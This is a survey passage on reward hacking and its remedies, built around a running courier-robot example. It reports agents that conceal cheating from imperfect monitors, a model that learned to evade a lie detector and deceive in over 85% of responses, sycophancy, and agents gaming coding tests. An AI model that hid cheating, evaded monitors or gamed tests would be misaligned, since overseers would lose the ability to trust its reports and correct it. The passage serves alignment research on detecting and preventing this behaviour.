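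### When a penalty favours concealment

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models in more detail what happens when a developer penalises cheating. On each task the agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way the monitor notices less often, or report that the task is impossible. Finishing a task or cheating successfully earns a reward of 1. The penalty is the loss of this reward when the monitor notices the cheating.

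Suppose, for illustration, that honest work costs the agent 0.1, cheating costs 0.05 and concealing it costs another 0.05. The monitor notices 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating. The average payoffs are then as follows, if the agent knows which tasks are possible:

| Action | No correction | Penalty | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus 1.1 for a correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
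| Honest work, possible task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Giving up, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Report, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

Before the penalty is added, open cheating earns the highest reward on every task. The penalty makes honest work the highest-scoring option on possible tasks, where it earns 0.90 against 0.70. On impossible tasks, however, concealed cheating now earns the most. The monitor raises fewer alarms, so the developer may believe the problem is gone.

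The penalty makes concealed cheating more rewarding than open cheating if the difference in their detection rates exceeds the reward lost by concealing it. Here the difference is 0.7 and the loss is 0.05. To remove cheating from impossible tasks, the monitor would have to detect more than 90% of concealed cases. An agent that is unsure whether a task is possible may also cheat on tasks it could have done. If it assigns probability w to the task being impossible, honest work has an expected reward of 0.9(1 − w), which falls below the 0.70 expected from cheating once w exceeds about 22%.

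The developer could subtract a penalty as well as withholding the reward. If the monitor never raises false alarms, a penalty above 3.5 would make concealed cheating worse than giving up in this example. If it flags honest behaviour 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 7. If it flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating, no penalty is large enough. The developer also can't work out the right penalty from the monitor's alarms, because they don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

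Hochberg's payoffs are illustrative too, and nobody has tested whether the conditions hold for language models. Published experiments show that penalties can succeed or fail depending on the monitor. In an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, which Hochberg cites, models trained against an inaccurate lie detector learned to evade it and deceived in more than 85% of responses. They answered honestly when the detector was more accurate, or when training kept them closer to the original model. In Anthropic's experiment on production training, penalising the cheating prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour, although this cheating was easy to detect.

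Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models earned reward for passing a visible coding test. The penalties came from detectors that read the models' internal activity. The table gives the share of runs where the pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all the tests by more than 30 percentage points.

| Strength of penalty | Runs with a large gap |
|---|---|
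| 0 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Large gaps were less common in runs with stronger penalties, so strengthening the penalties seems to have done more good than harm in these runs. But a low detector score was poor evidence of good work. Of 67 runs that scored low on two versions of the detector's reading, 33 still had gaps of more than 10 points.

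Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses similar incentives but focuses more on what an agent learns about the purpose of a rule. An agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If violations still increase reward on average, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what their designers want. A courier that understood why its designers protect gardens would probably also leave an allotment alone, but one that had learned only to avoid the penalty would have no reason to. Training can also favour reasoning that finds excuses for a violation, even if the reward never scores the reasoning directly.

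Hochberg and Baum differ in how much they expect from better monitoring. In Hochberg's model, a penalty works where honest work earns enough reward or the monitor misses little. Baum agrees that a better monitor helps but warns that more training can also make an agent better at evading it. Developers would then have to keep the monitor ahead of the agent, and even one failure might be unacceptable if agents become capable of causing major harm.

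### Removing the reward and paying for honest reports

In Hochberg's model, the most dependable correction is to stop rewarding the violation. If an agent earned reward by rewriting its tests, the developer can make the tests read-only and score the work on other tests that the agent never sees. Cheating then takes effort and earns nothing, whether or not anyone notices, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. But the developer has to find the flaw first. If monitors reveal only some of the flaws, the others will remain after repairs, and training may favour those instead.

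The other proposal is to reward the agent for saying truthfully that it can't do a task. Suppose the road is closed and the monitor detects 30% of garden crossings, each of which then incurs a penalty of 5. Crossing is worth 8.5 on average, so the courier will come back and report the closure only if this earns more than 8.5. But a delivery by road earns only 8, so the designers have to check that the road is closed, or the courier will report closures that don't exist.

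The LessWrong post *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* suggests giving an accepted report of a flawed test a score of about 110%, more than for passing it. This corresponds to the 1.1 in the last column of the payoff table, where reporting an impossible task scores higher than concealed cheating. Rewarding only correct reports prevents false alarms, but it makes reporting risky for an agent that isn't sure the task is impossible. With the same numbers, concealed cheating still has the highest expected reward when the agent puts the chance that a task is impossible between about 22% and 64%. Hochberg's formula implies that cheating would no longer be the best option in this range if the developer checked about 47% of reports and rewarded the rest without checking. However, the developer would need to know the reward for concealed cheating to calculate that percentage.

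The order of the changes also matters. Hochberg simulated a single network trained on all the tasks together. When the reward for reports was introduced at the same time as the penalty, concealed cheating had not given way to reports by the end of training in about half the runs with a simple training algorithm, and in every run with Adam, a widely used one. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs. A likely reason is that a false report on a possible task earns less than honest work, so training on possible tasks weakens the network's tendency to report.

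Agents may need only a clear opportunity to report problems. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents a structured way to report broken tests. Reward hacking fell from 23.6% to 5.3% with no measured loss of performance, even though the agents received no extra reward for using the channel. During the July 2026 incident, by contrast, the few agents that considered alerting people didn't do so, partly because they saw no way to.

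According to Hochberg, OpenAI responded to that incident by expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also leaves the training rewards unchanged for runs that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalising those runs could teach models to hide the behaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. These reports come after the violation, whereas rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible gives it an alternative to committing one.

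Baum and colleagues support rewarding agents for stopping and handing a decision back. They think this will have fewer drawbacks as agents improve, because agents will be able to complete more tasks legitimately. But developers might respond to the improvement by setting harder tasks, and more capable agents may also find better workarounds. For rules that no gain should outweigh, Baum and colleagues would rather remove the option of breaking them.

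Rewarding reports also does not deter harmful actions taken just because they are quicker. When the road is open, the courier has no obstacle to report, and an unnoticed trip through the garden still earns 2 more than taking the road.

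## Treating the reward as uncertain evidence of intent

The courier crosses gardens because it acts as if its reward function fully described what its designers want. In the paper about the robot and the lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose inverse reward design, which instead treats a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with particular surroundings in mind, so the robot works out which true rewards could have led a sensible designer to choose it for those surroundings, and remains uncertain which of them is correct.

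### From one proxy to many possible rewards

Suppose the true return of a trajectory is w*·φ, where φ counts features of the trajectory, such as steps on grass, and w* lists their true weights. The designer writes a proxy with weights w̃ for a training environment M. Designers make mistakes, but they are more likely to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour in M:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

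Here φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows w̃ in M, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written.

The courier's designers had streets without gardens in mind. Suppose they could write a proxy that rewards deliveries, which sends the robot along the road, or one that rewards waiting in the depot. The robot initially assigns equal probability to a road delivery being truly worth 8 or −8. With β = 0.25, designers who value a delivery at 8 would choose the delivery proxy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and designers who value it at −8 would choose it 12% of the time. Because the designers chose the delivery proxy, the robot now assigns an 88% probability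 to a road delivery being worth 8.

The same calculation gives the robot no information about gardens. Let g be the true weight on crossing a garden, so that the short cut is worth 10 + g. The training streets have no gardens, so the garden count is zero under either proxy, and g drops out of both the exponential and Z. Designers with a g of −20 would have chosen the delivery proxy as often as designers with a g of 0 or 20. The robot's beliefs about g therefore don't change, even though the proxy gives gardens a weight of 0. The comparisons in the flower-bed example also left the weight on plants undetermined, but ordinary training settles on one value anyway instead of keeping all the possible values, as inverse reward design does.

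Computing Z exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other treats the proxy's behaviour in the training environment as β expert demonstrations and infers a reward from them.

### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty alone does not make a robot cautious. Suppose the courier considers three values of g equally likely and, for now, has no doubts about the value of road deliveries:

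| Behaviour | g = −20 | g = 0 | g = 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cut through the garden | −10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | −10 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average return goes through the garden. Because returns are linear in the weights, this is the same as planning with the average reward function. The average return would still be 10 if the possible values of g were −1,000, 0 and 1,000. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which infers a true reward from several proxies, plans this way for simplicity and acknowledges that this disregards uncertainty. The robot would avoid the garden only if its average estimate of g were below −2, so it would have to suspect harm from the start.

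Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of reward functions from the robot's beliefs and choose the trajectory whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest. The courier then takes the road, or stays in the depot if roadworks close the road. It doesn't need to be told that gardens matter, as long as it recognises that its designers' choice of reward function carried no information about them.

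The robot can find the worst case once for a whole trajectory or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more cautious because it can assume a different reward function at every step. It was also much more robust in preliminary tests, probably because a different sampled function can then give each type of terrain a low reward, so no single function has to do so for all of them.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward function is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every return in the g = −20 column does not change which behaviour is best under that reward function. But the column becomes 108, 90 and 100, so the worst case is 8 for the road and 10 for the garden, and the robot drives through the flowers.

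The remedy is to measure every reward function relative to the same behaviour, and the choice of behaviour determines what the robot does when it is uncertain. Suppose the courier's sample also includes the 12% possibility that road deliveries are worth −8. If the courier measures returns relative to staying in the depot, it never leaves, because the worst case for the road is −8. If it measures them relative to taking the road, the road always scores 0 and the worst case for the depot is −8, so it keeps delivering. The tests compared three reference points: the starting state, the robot's average behaviour in training, and a measure based on all possible trajectories. Average training behaviour worked best, perhaps because the test maps were similar to the training map.

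### The lava experiments

The experiments used simulated grids where the robot had to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the simulated designer had not considered. The experiments compared inverse reward design with a robot that took the proxy literally, measuring the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

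In the simpler versions, the robot had features that identified each terrain. One of these versions imitated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The designer might have meant the reward to depend on either sensor, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected.

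The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. To turn these values into a proxy, the designer either fitted a linear function to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, or trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target and gave each cell the value of its label.

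Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava, and it avoided lava reliably in the simpler versions. The pattern was much the same with raw numbers. The classifier made the problem harder for every method, partly because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

These results show that a robot can avoid a harm its designer forgot, even without a feature for it. But the robot was given the training map the designer had in mind, and the equivalent context is much harder to specify for a reward model trained on a large collection of conversations. Counting visits to lava does not measure how much useful behaviour the robot gave up.

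### What the method takes for granted

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Likewise, the courier would avoid a new cycle path that its designers would have been glad for it to use.

The rewards the robot considers must also include one close to the true reward. The experiments used only rewards that were linear in the features. If the robot saw terrain as mixtures of red, green and blue, there might be no linear function that penalised lava and scored everything else correctly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction to linear rewards. It requires only that the robot can assign probabilities to the possible true rewards and update them approximately.

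A more serious problem is that inverse reward design assumes designers make random mistakes. Suppose the training streets did have gardens, and the designers watched the robot cross them without noticing the damage. The robot would treat their satisfaction with the proxy as evidence that crossing gardens is fine. The method therefore protects against harm in situations the designers never considered, but not against harm they overlooked in situations they did consider.

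Today's language models could start with better guesses. Dragan recalls worrying in the mid-2010s that a robot told to clean a room would not know to leave a house of cards standing. Google's Gemini models can now work that out. The difficulty is turning such knowledge into a training objective. In one of Dragan's examples, a model that had to explain its answer rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy, but the same model accepted the plan when it could only say yes or no.

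### Asking and deferring

A robot that does not know whether a garden matters could ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be key to dealing with misspecified rewards. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about it from what the person does and says, so it can have a reason to ask questions or let the person stop it.

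Suppose the road is closed and the courier still considers the three values of g equally likely. Crossing the garden without asking is worth 10 on average, and staying in the depot is worth 0. If the courier asks, a well-informed person will allow the crossing when it is worth 10 or 30 and refuse when it is worth −10. Asking is therefore worth (0 + 10 + 30)/3, or about 13.3, so the courier should ask unless doing so costs more than 3.3. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action and doing nothing is worth 0, then

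average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

This means that asking a person who always answers correctly never does worse than acting on a guess, leaving aside the cost of asking.

The advantage of asking depends on how reliable the person is and how uncertain the robot is. If the courier expects a wrong answer more than 20% of the time, it estimates that it will do better by crossing without asking. If it is certain that gardens don't matter, it gains nothing by asking.

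The main objection to assistance games is that a robot with a wrong model of people can be confidently wrong. Suppose the road is open and the courier assigns a 99% probability to crossing the garden being harmless (g = 0) and 1% to g being −20. The owner tells it to stop. The courier assumes that people give the wrong answer 20% of the time, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability that crossing is harmless only to 96%. It still values the garden route at about 9.2 and the road at 8, so it drives on. A second order to stop would make it take the road if it assumed that people's mistakes were independent. If it assumed instead that this owner was consistently wrong about gardens, any number of orders would make no difference.

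Designers could require the robot to obey an instruction to stop instead of treating it as evidence, but then the robot's reasoning about rewards would no longer protect the garden. Dragan argues that people will have many chances to correct a system that sincerely believes they want what it is doing, because it has no reason to hide its actions. Dragan worries more about systems that know people would object, and thinks that AI models should learn to ask for oversight before consequential decisions. Openness helps only if someone notices the harm in time to prevent or undo it, and in the garden no one would notice until the first row of flowers was lost.

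### Ensembles of reward models

A large neural network can represent too many reward functions to list, so developers of language models often approximate this range with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons. They treat disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty and can also use it to choose which comparisons to collect next.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

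- The mean.
- The lowest score, as in worst-case planning.
- The mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how much disagreement costs.

The experiments used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained ensembles of five much smaller models to imitate it. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Under the two cautious rules, true quality showed no sign of its usual decline as N grew to 12,500. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over single reward models. In reinforcement learning, preventing the decline also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

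Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

r̃ = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average covers the rewards r that the developer considers possible. The effect is as if an opponent could make low rewards more probable, but faced a penalty that grew as it moved further from the developer's beliefs. When β is very large, the opponent has no influence and r̃ is the mean; as β approaches 0, r̃ approaches the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, r̃ is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

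Suppose the road is closed, eight of the courier's ten reward models score the garden at 10, two score it at −10, and all ten score the depot at 0.

| β | Garden's score by the full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | −6.8 | −10 |
| 1 | −8.4 | −26 |

The courier crosses the garden in the first two rows and stays in the depot in the other two. The last score, −26, is lower than any member gave, because the members' scores form two clusters, nothing like a bell curve. Variance is also hard to estimate from a few members, and with five, Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71%.

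The arbitrary zero is also a problem here, because the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless if each member has a different zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

### Why an ensemble can share a blind spot

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste's team. Coste's reward models had all started from the same pretrained network, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they often gave different scores to the answers that language models produced after training. Ensembles built from different pretrained networks did better than those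 built from one. In one test on summaries, best-of-N answers selected with the more varied ensemble beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less varied ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even the varied ensembles shared some errors. In one set of comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble's score, about half of the model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. Models trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave them less to get wrong. All the ensemble's members scored these changes as improvements, so the ensemble gave no warning.

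The flower-bed example, where training left the weight on plants at its starting value, shows how this can happen. If the members' starting values differ widely, their scores for flower beds will also differ, and a cautious rule will avoid flower beds. But developers often add a term that shrinks unused weights towards zero. Every member then scores the flower bed above gravel, and none has the negative weight on plants that would fit the comparisons just as well. An ensemble contains only the reward functions that training tends to produce, which can be a small fraction of those that fit the data.

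Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If J members have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Adding members shrinks the first term but not the second, so the variance never falls below ρσ². In one test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones. The test may have overstated this correlation, because it measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all the judges being tested.

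Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model gives the garden a score of 10, the garden may be worth 10, or it may be worth −10 and every score is 20 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

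Larger ensembles therefore converge on the wrong answer if their members share a bias. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider n reward models produced by independent runs of the same training procedure. They compare a policy optimised for the models' mean score with one optimised for the procedure's average reward function. As n grows, the gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble solves the problem if that average function is right, but if the function scores gardens at 10, even a thousand reward models will lead the policy to send the courier through the flowers.

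Recent experiments fit this account. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators at first improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With longer training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator. Afrin and Shihab found a modest benefit from using up to five judges to choose among a small model's answers to similar problems. Five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did on average, and overstated the quality of their choice less. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, clearly beat the mean at picking correct answers.

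### Pessimism without an ensemble

A single reward model can also learn to be pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, take a trained reward model and use best-of-N sampling to find the answers it rates highest. They then adjust it to lower

(score of those answers − score of a reference policy's answers) + β · (loss on the human comparisons)

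The first part lowers the scores of whatever the search finds, and the second keeps the reward model consistent with people's recorded choices. Using the new scores to choose summaries raised the share judged better than human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning on the new scores also worked well without a KL penalty, although the policy moved far from the original data.

In the courier example, the search would find the garden route, and no comparison would stop the adjustment from lowering that route's score below the road's. This could correct a blind spot shared by every member of an ensemble, but only if the search finds the harmful behaviour during the adjustment. If people had preferred clips with hidden damage, the second part of the formula would preserve that mistake.

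Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar answers directly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on answers that the language model typically gives. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a constant multiple of its error from the reward. The results below use best-of-N sampling with 512 answers per question. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of reasoning problems.

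| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most typical answer worked best, so using the reward model's scores made the results worse. The method doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it could flag a garden crossing that every model in an ensemble scored highly. But it measures how unusual an answer is, not how harmful. If the courier already cut through gardens on most of its trips, crossing them would be typical and the penalty would be small.

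## Training the reward model on behaviour it has not seen

A cautious courier robot avoids gardens without learning whether they matter. Its designers could instead collect a judgement about gardens before the robot encounters one, and train the reward model on it. But they left gardens out because they hadn't thought of them, so the missing cases have to come from something other than their own imagination.

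### Inventing behaviour to ask about

In ReQueST, a method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a computer invents the behaviour and a person judges it:

1. The designers record what happens in the environment and train a model to predict how it responds to each action.
2. An optimiser uses this environment model to construct a trajectory that nobody has carried out.
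3. A person labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Supervised learning refits an ensemble of reward models to all the labels collected so far.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. An agent acts only after that, using the environment model and the reward model to plan.

The optimiser looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

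J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability that the environment model gives the trajectory, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. J is one of four criteria, and each round produces one trajectory for each of them:

| Criterion | What it can catch | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement within the ensemble | Behaviour whose label is likely to change the reward model | A flower bed, if the models give plants different weights |
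| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model overrates | The garden short cut, which scores 10 |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour that is rare in ordinary data, and mistakes about what is unsafe | Driving into a wall |
| Novelty | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far, whatever its score | Any garden |

No single search criterion is enough. In the variant with the stiff gate, the garden scores 7 and the road 8, so a search for the highest predicted reward finds the road, not the garden. If every model in the ensemble gives the garden 7, a search for disagreement misses it too. A search for novelty could still find the garden, but much unfamiliar behaviour is harmless. In a car-racing game, a search for novelty produced clips of the car standing still, because the existing data mostly showed it moving.

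Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labelled each step using the true reward. In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. In two baselines, the users labelled only behaviour that an agent had carried out in training. These baselines recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

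The invented trajectories also exposed a mistake before any agent could act on it. The goal was up and to the right of the training start, and the reward model at first predicted that going further in that direction was always good. The search for high predicted reward therefore produced trajectories to the far corner, which the simulated user labelled as neutral.

These results show what the method can do under favourable conditions. Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task as a sanity check, with a hand-written environment model and a search that could place the agent anywhere in the square. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. The racing game was a harder test because the environment model had to be learned from images. ReQueST beat the baselines there too. Removing the search for low predicted reward reduced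 performance the most, because the car rarely left the road without that search.

The two tasks needed opposite settings of λ. Navigation required unrealistic trajectories because realistic ones never reached the trap. In the racing game, realistic trajectories worked best because unrealistic ones could be hard for a person to interpret. The courier's designers would face the same trade-off. If the search stays close to their recordings, it may never leave the street. But if it moves too far from them, the environment model may show the robot gliding over flowers that spring back up, which would give a person watching the clip no reason to object.

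### A test with human feedback

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena through its own camera and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours in total to provide the data for the environment model. Training the reward model took only 10 more hours of human work. Contractors watched clips the environment model had generated and drew a curve rating how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 from searches for high and low predicted reward.

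Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in its best case before it learned to avoid the edge. The contractors who explored the arena caused all of ReQueST's falls by mistake. The finished ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard algorithm's agent collected all three.

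In another version, the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them determined the standard algorithm's reward. Its agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept the reward high whatever it did next, and barely collected any apples. ReQueST's agent learned from the contractors' curves instead and was the only one that could do the task.

But the contractors' curves were an incomplete reward. They rose as the agent approached an apple, so the agent would have earned the most reward by standing beside one forever, much as the Atari agent stayed at the top of its ladder. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by manually adding a bonus of 100 whenever an apple seemed to disappear at close range.

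Removing every recording of a fall from the environment model's training data made no significant difference to safety. People could mark down the approach to the edge, so they didn't need to see a fall. But this only works when there is some warning of danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation can go from safe to unsafe in an instant. The courier has a related problem, because it passes garden gates on ordinary deliveries and marking down every approach to a gate would also penalise useful trips.

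The method also relies on people being able to recognise harm when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues expect people to manage this for current tasks, but warn that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognise.

### Searching for answers that a reward model overrates

For a language model, an invented behaviour is just text, so the search doesn't need an environment model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the process as a game in which one player fits a reward model to all the human feedback so far and the other trains a policy to exploit it. The first player then refits the reward model with feedback on the exploits included. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues resembles this game, because it collects comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. Newer methods train a separate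 attacker to look for errors, so that they can correct the reward model before training the real policy on it.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train the attacker with two reward models. As long as the target model scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers, the attacker earns

(target model's score) − λ · (second model's score)

The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target rates well and the second model rates very badly. Training then adds about 1,000 of these answers to the comparisons, automatically marking each as worse than an ordinary answer.

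The search found errors in three leading reward models. People who checked a sample agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. The same search stopped finding errors in a smaller reward model after two rounds of retraining. Language models trained with the corrected reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one, though the whole process took three times as much computing.

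This search steers away from errors that the target and the second reward model share. Suppose λ is 10 and the target gives the garden route a score of 10. If the second model gives it −10, the attacker receives a reward of 110 for proposing it. If the second model also gives it 10, the attacker receives −90 and learns to avoid gardens.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a method that needs no second reward model. It reverses the labels in the human comparisons and trains a language model on the result, so that the model tends to write bad answers. As the model writes, the method repeatedly picks, from the likeliest next words, one that the reward model scores highly. This produces bad answers with high scores, and the opposite procedure produces good answers with low scores. Retraining on both made reward models more robust on average to padding,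 repetition, capital letters and misspelt harmful words, without making them less accurate on ordinary comparisons. But the original comparisons determine what the method treats as a bad answer. If none of them involved gardens, reversing the labels would not specifically train the language model to write about driving through one.

### What retraining leaves behind

A reward model trained to resist one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) took answers that people had rejected and made small edits over up to 512 rounds, trying to raise each one's score above that of the preferred answer. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers to see whether the score rose. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained against several kinds of attack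 at once.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, repeated or missing words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word changes chosen using the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word changes suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The third attack, which was not used in training, still nearly always succeeded, but it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. A language model trained on the corrected reward improved slightly. Another language model, used as a judge, picked its answers in about 46% of comparisons, compared with about 39% to 43% for a model trained on the ordinary reward.

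These methods can label new examples automatically because a rejected answer is still bad after a few typing errors are added. Retraining therefore needs no new human labels, but it mostly teaches the reward model to be consistent about faults that people have already judged. When a search finds a new kind of behaviour, a person still has to decide whether it is harmful.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared retraining with a separate detector, which they call an auditor. An attacker first learns to exploit a fixed reward model while the auditor learns to spot the exploits from the reward model's internal features. During later training, the auditor estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine, and the policy receives the reward multiplied by A^γ. With γ = 2, an answer that is 90% likely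 to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, while one that is 20% likely keeps 4%. (The scale matters, since shrinking a negative reward would raise it.)

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing coding tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
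| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed much of the problem, but nearly a third of the coding answers still gamed the tests. Beigi and colleagues suggest that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a reward model that developers have corrected only once. But their auditor was also fixed by this stage, so its advantage must come partly from something else, perhaps from information that is present in the internal features but lost in the final score.

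The auditor was less useful against kinds of exploit it hadn't trained on. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or excessive length detected the other fairly well, ranking a genuine answer above an exploit about 76% of the time. For auditors transferring to or from gaming of coding tests, this fell to between 55% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. HARVE, Liu and colleagues' method of repairing a reward model by editing its final layer, also needs examples of the flaws it is meant to remove.

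### Repairing the reward after a flaw appears

Designers can also start with a reward they wrote by hand, see what an agent does with it, and correct only what goes wrong. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which compares the optimised policy with a reference policy, does this by adding a learned correction g:

repaired reward = original proxy + g

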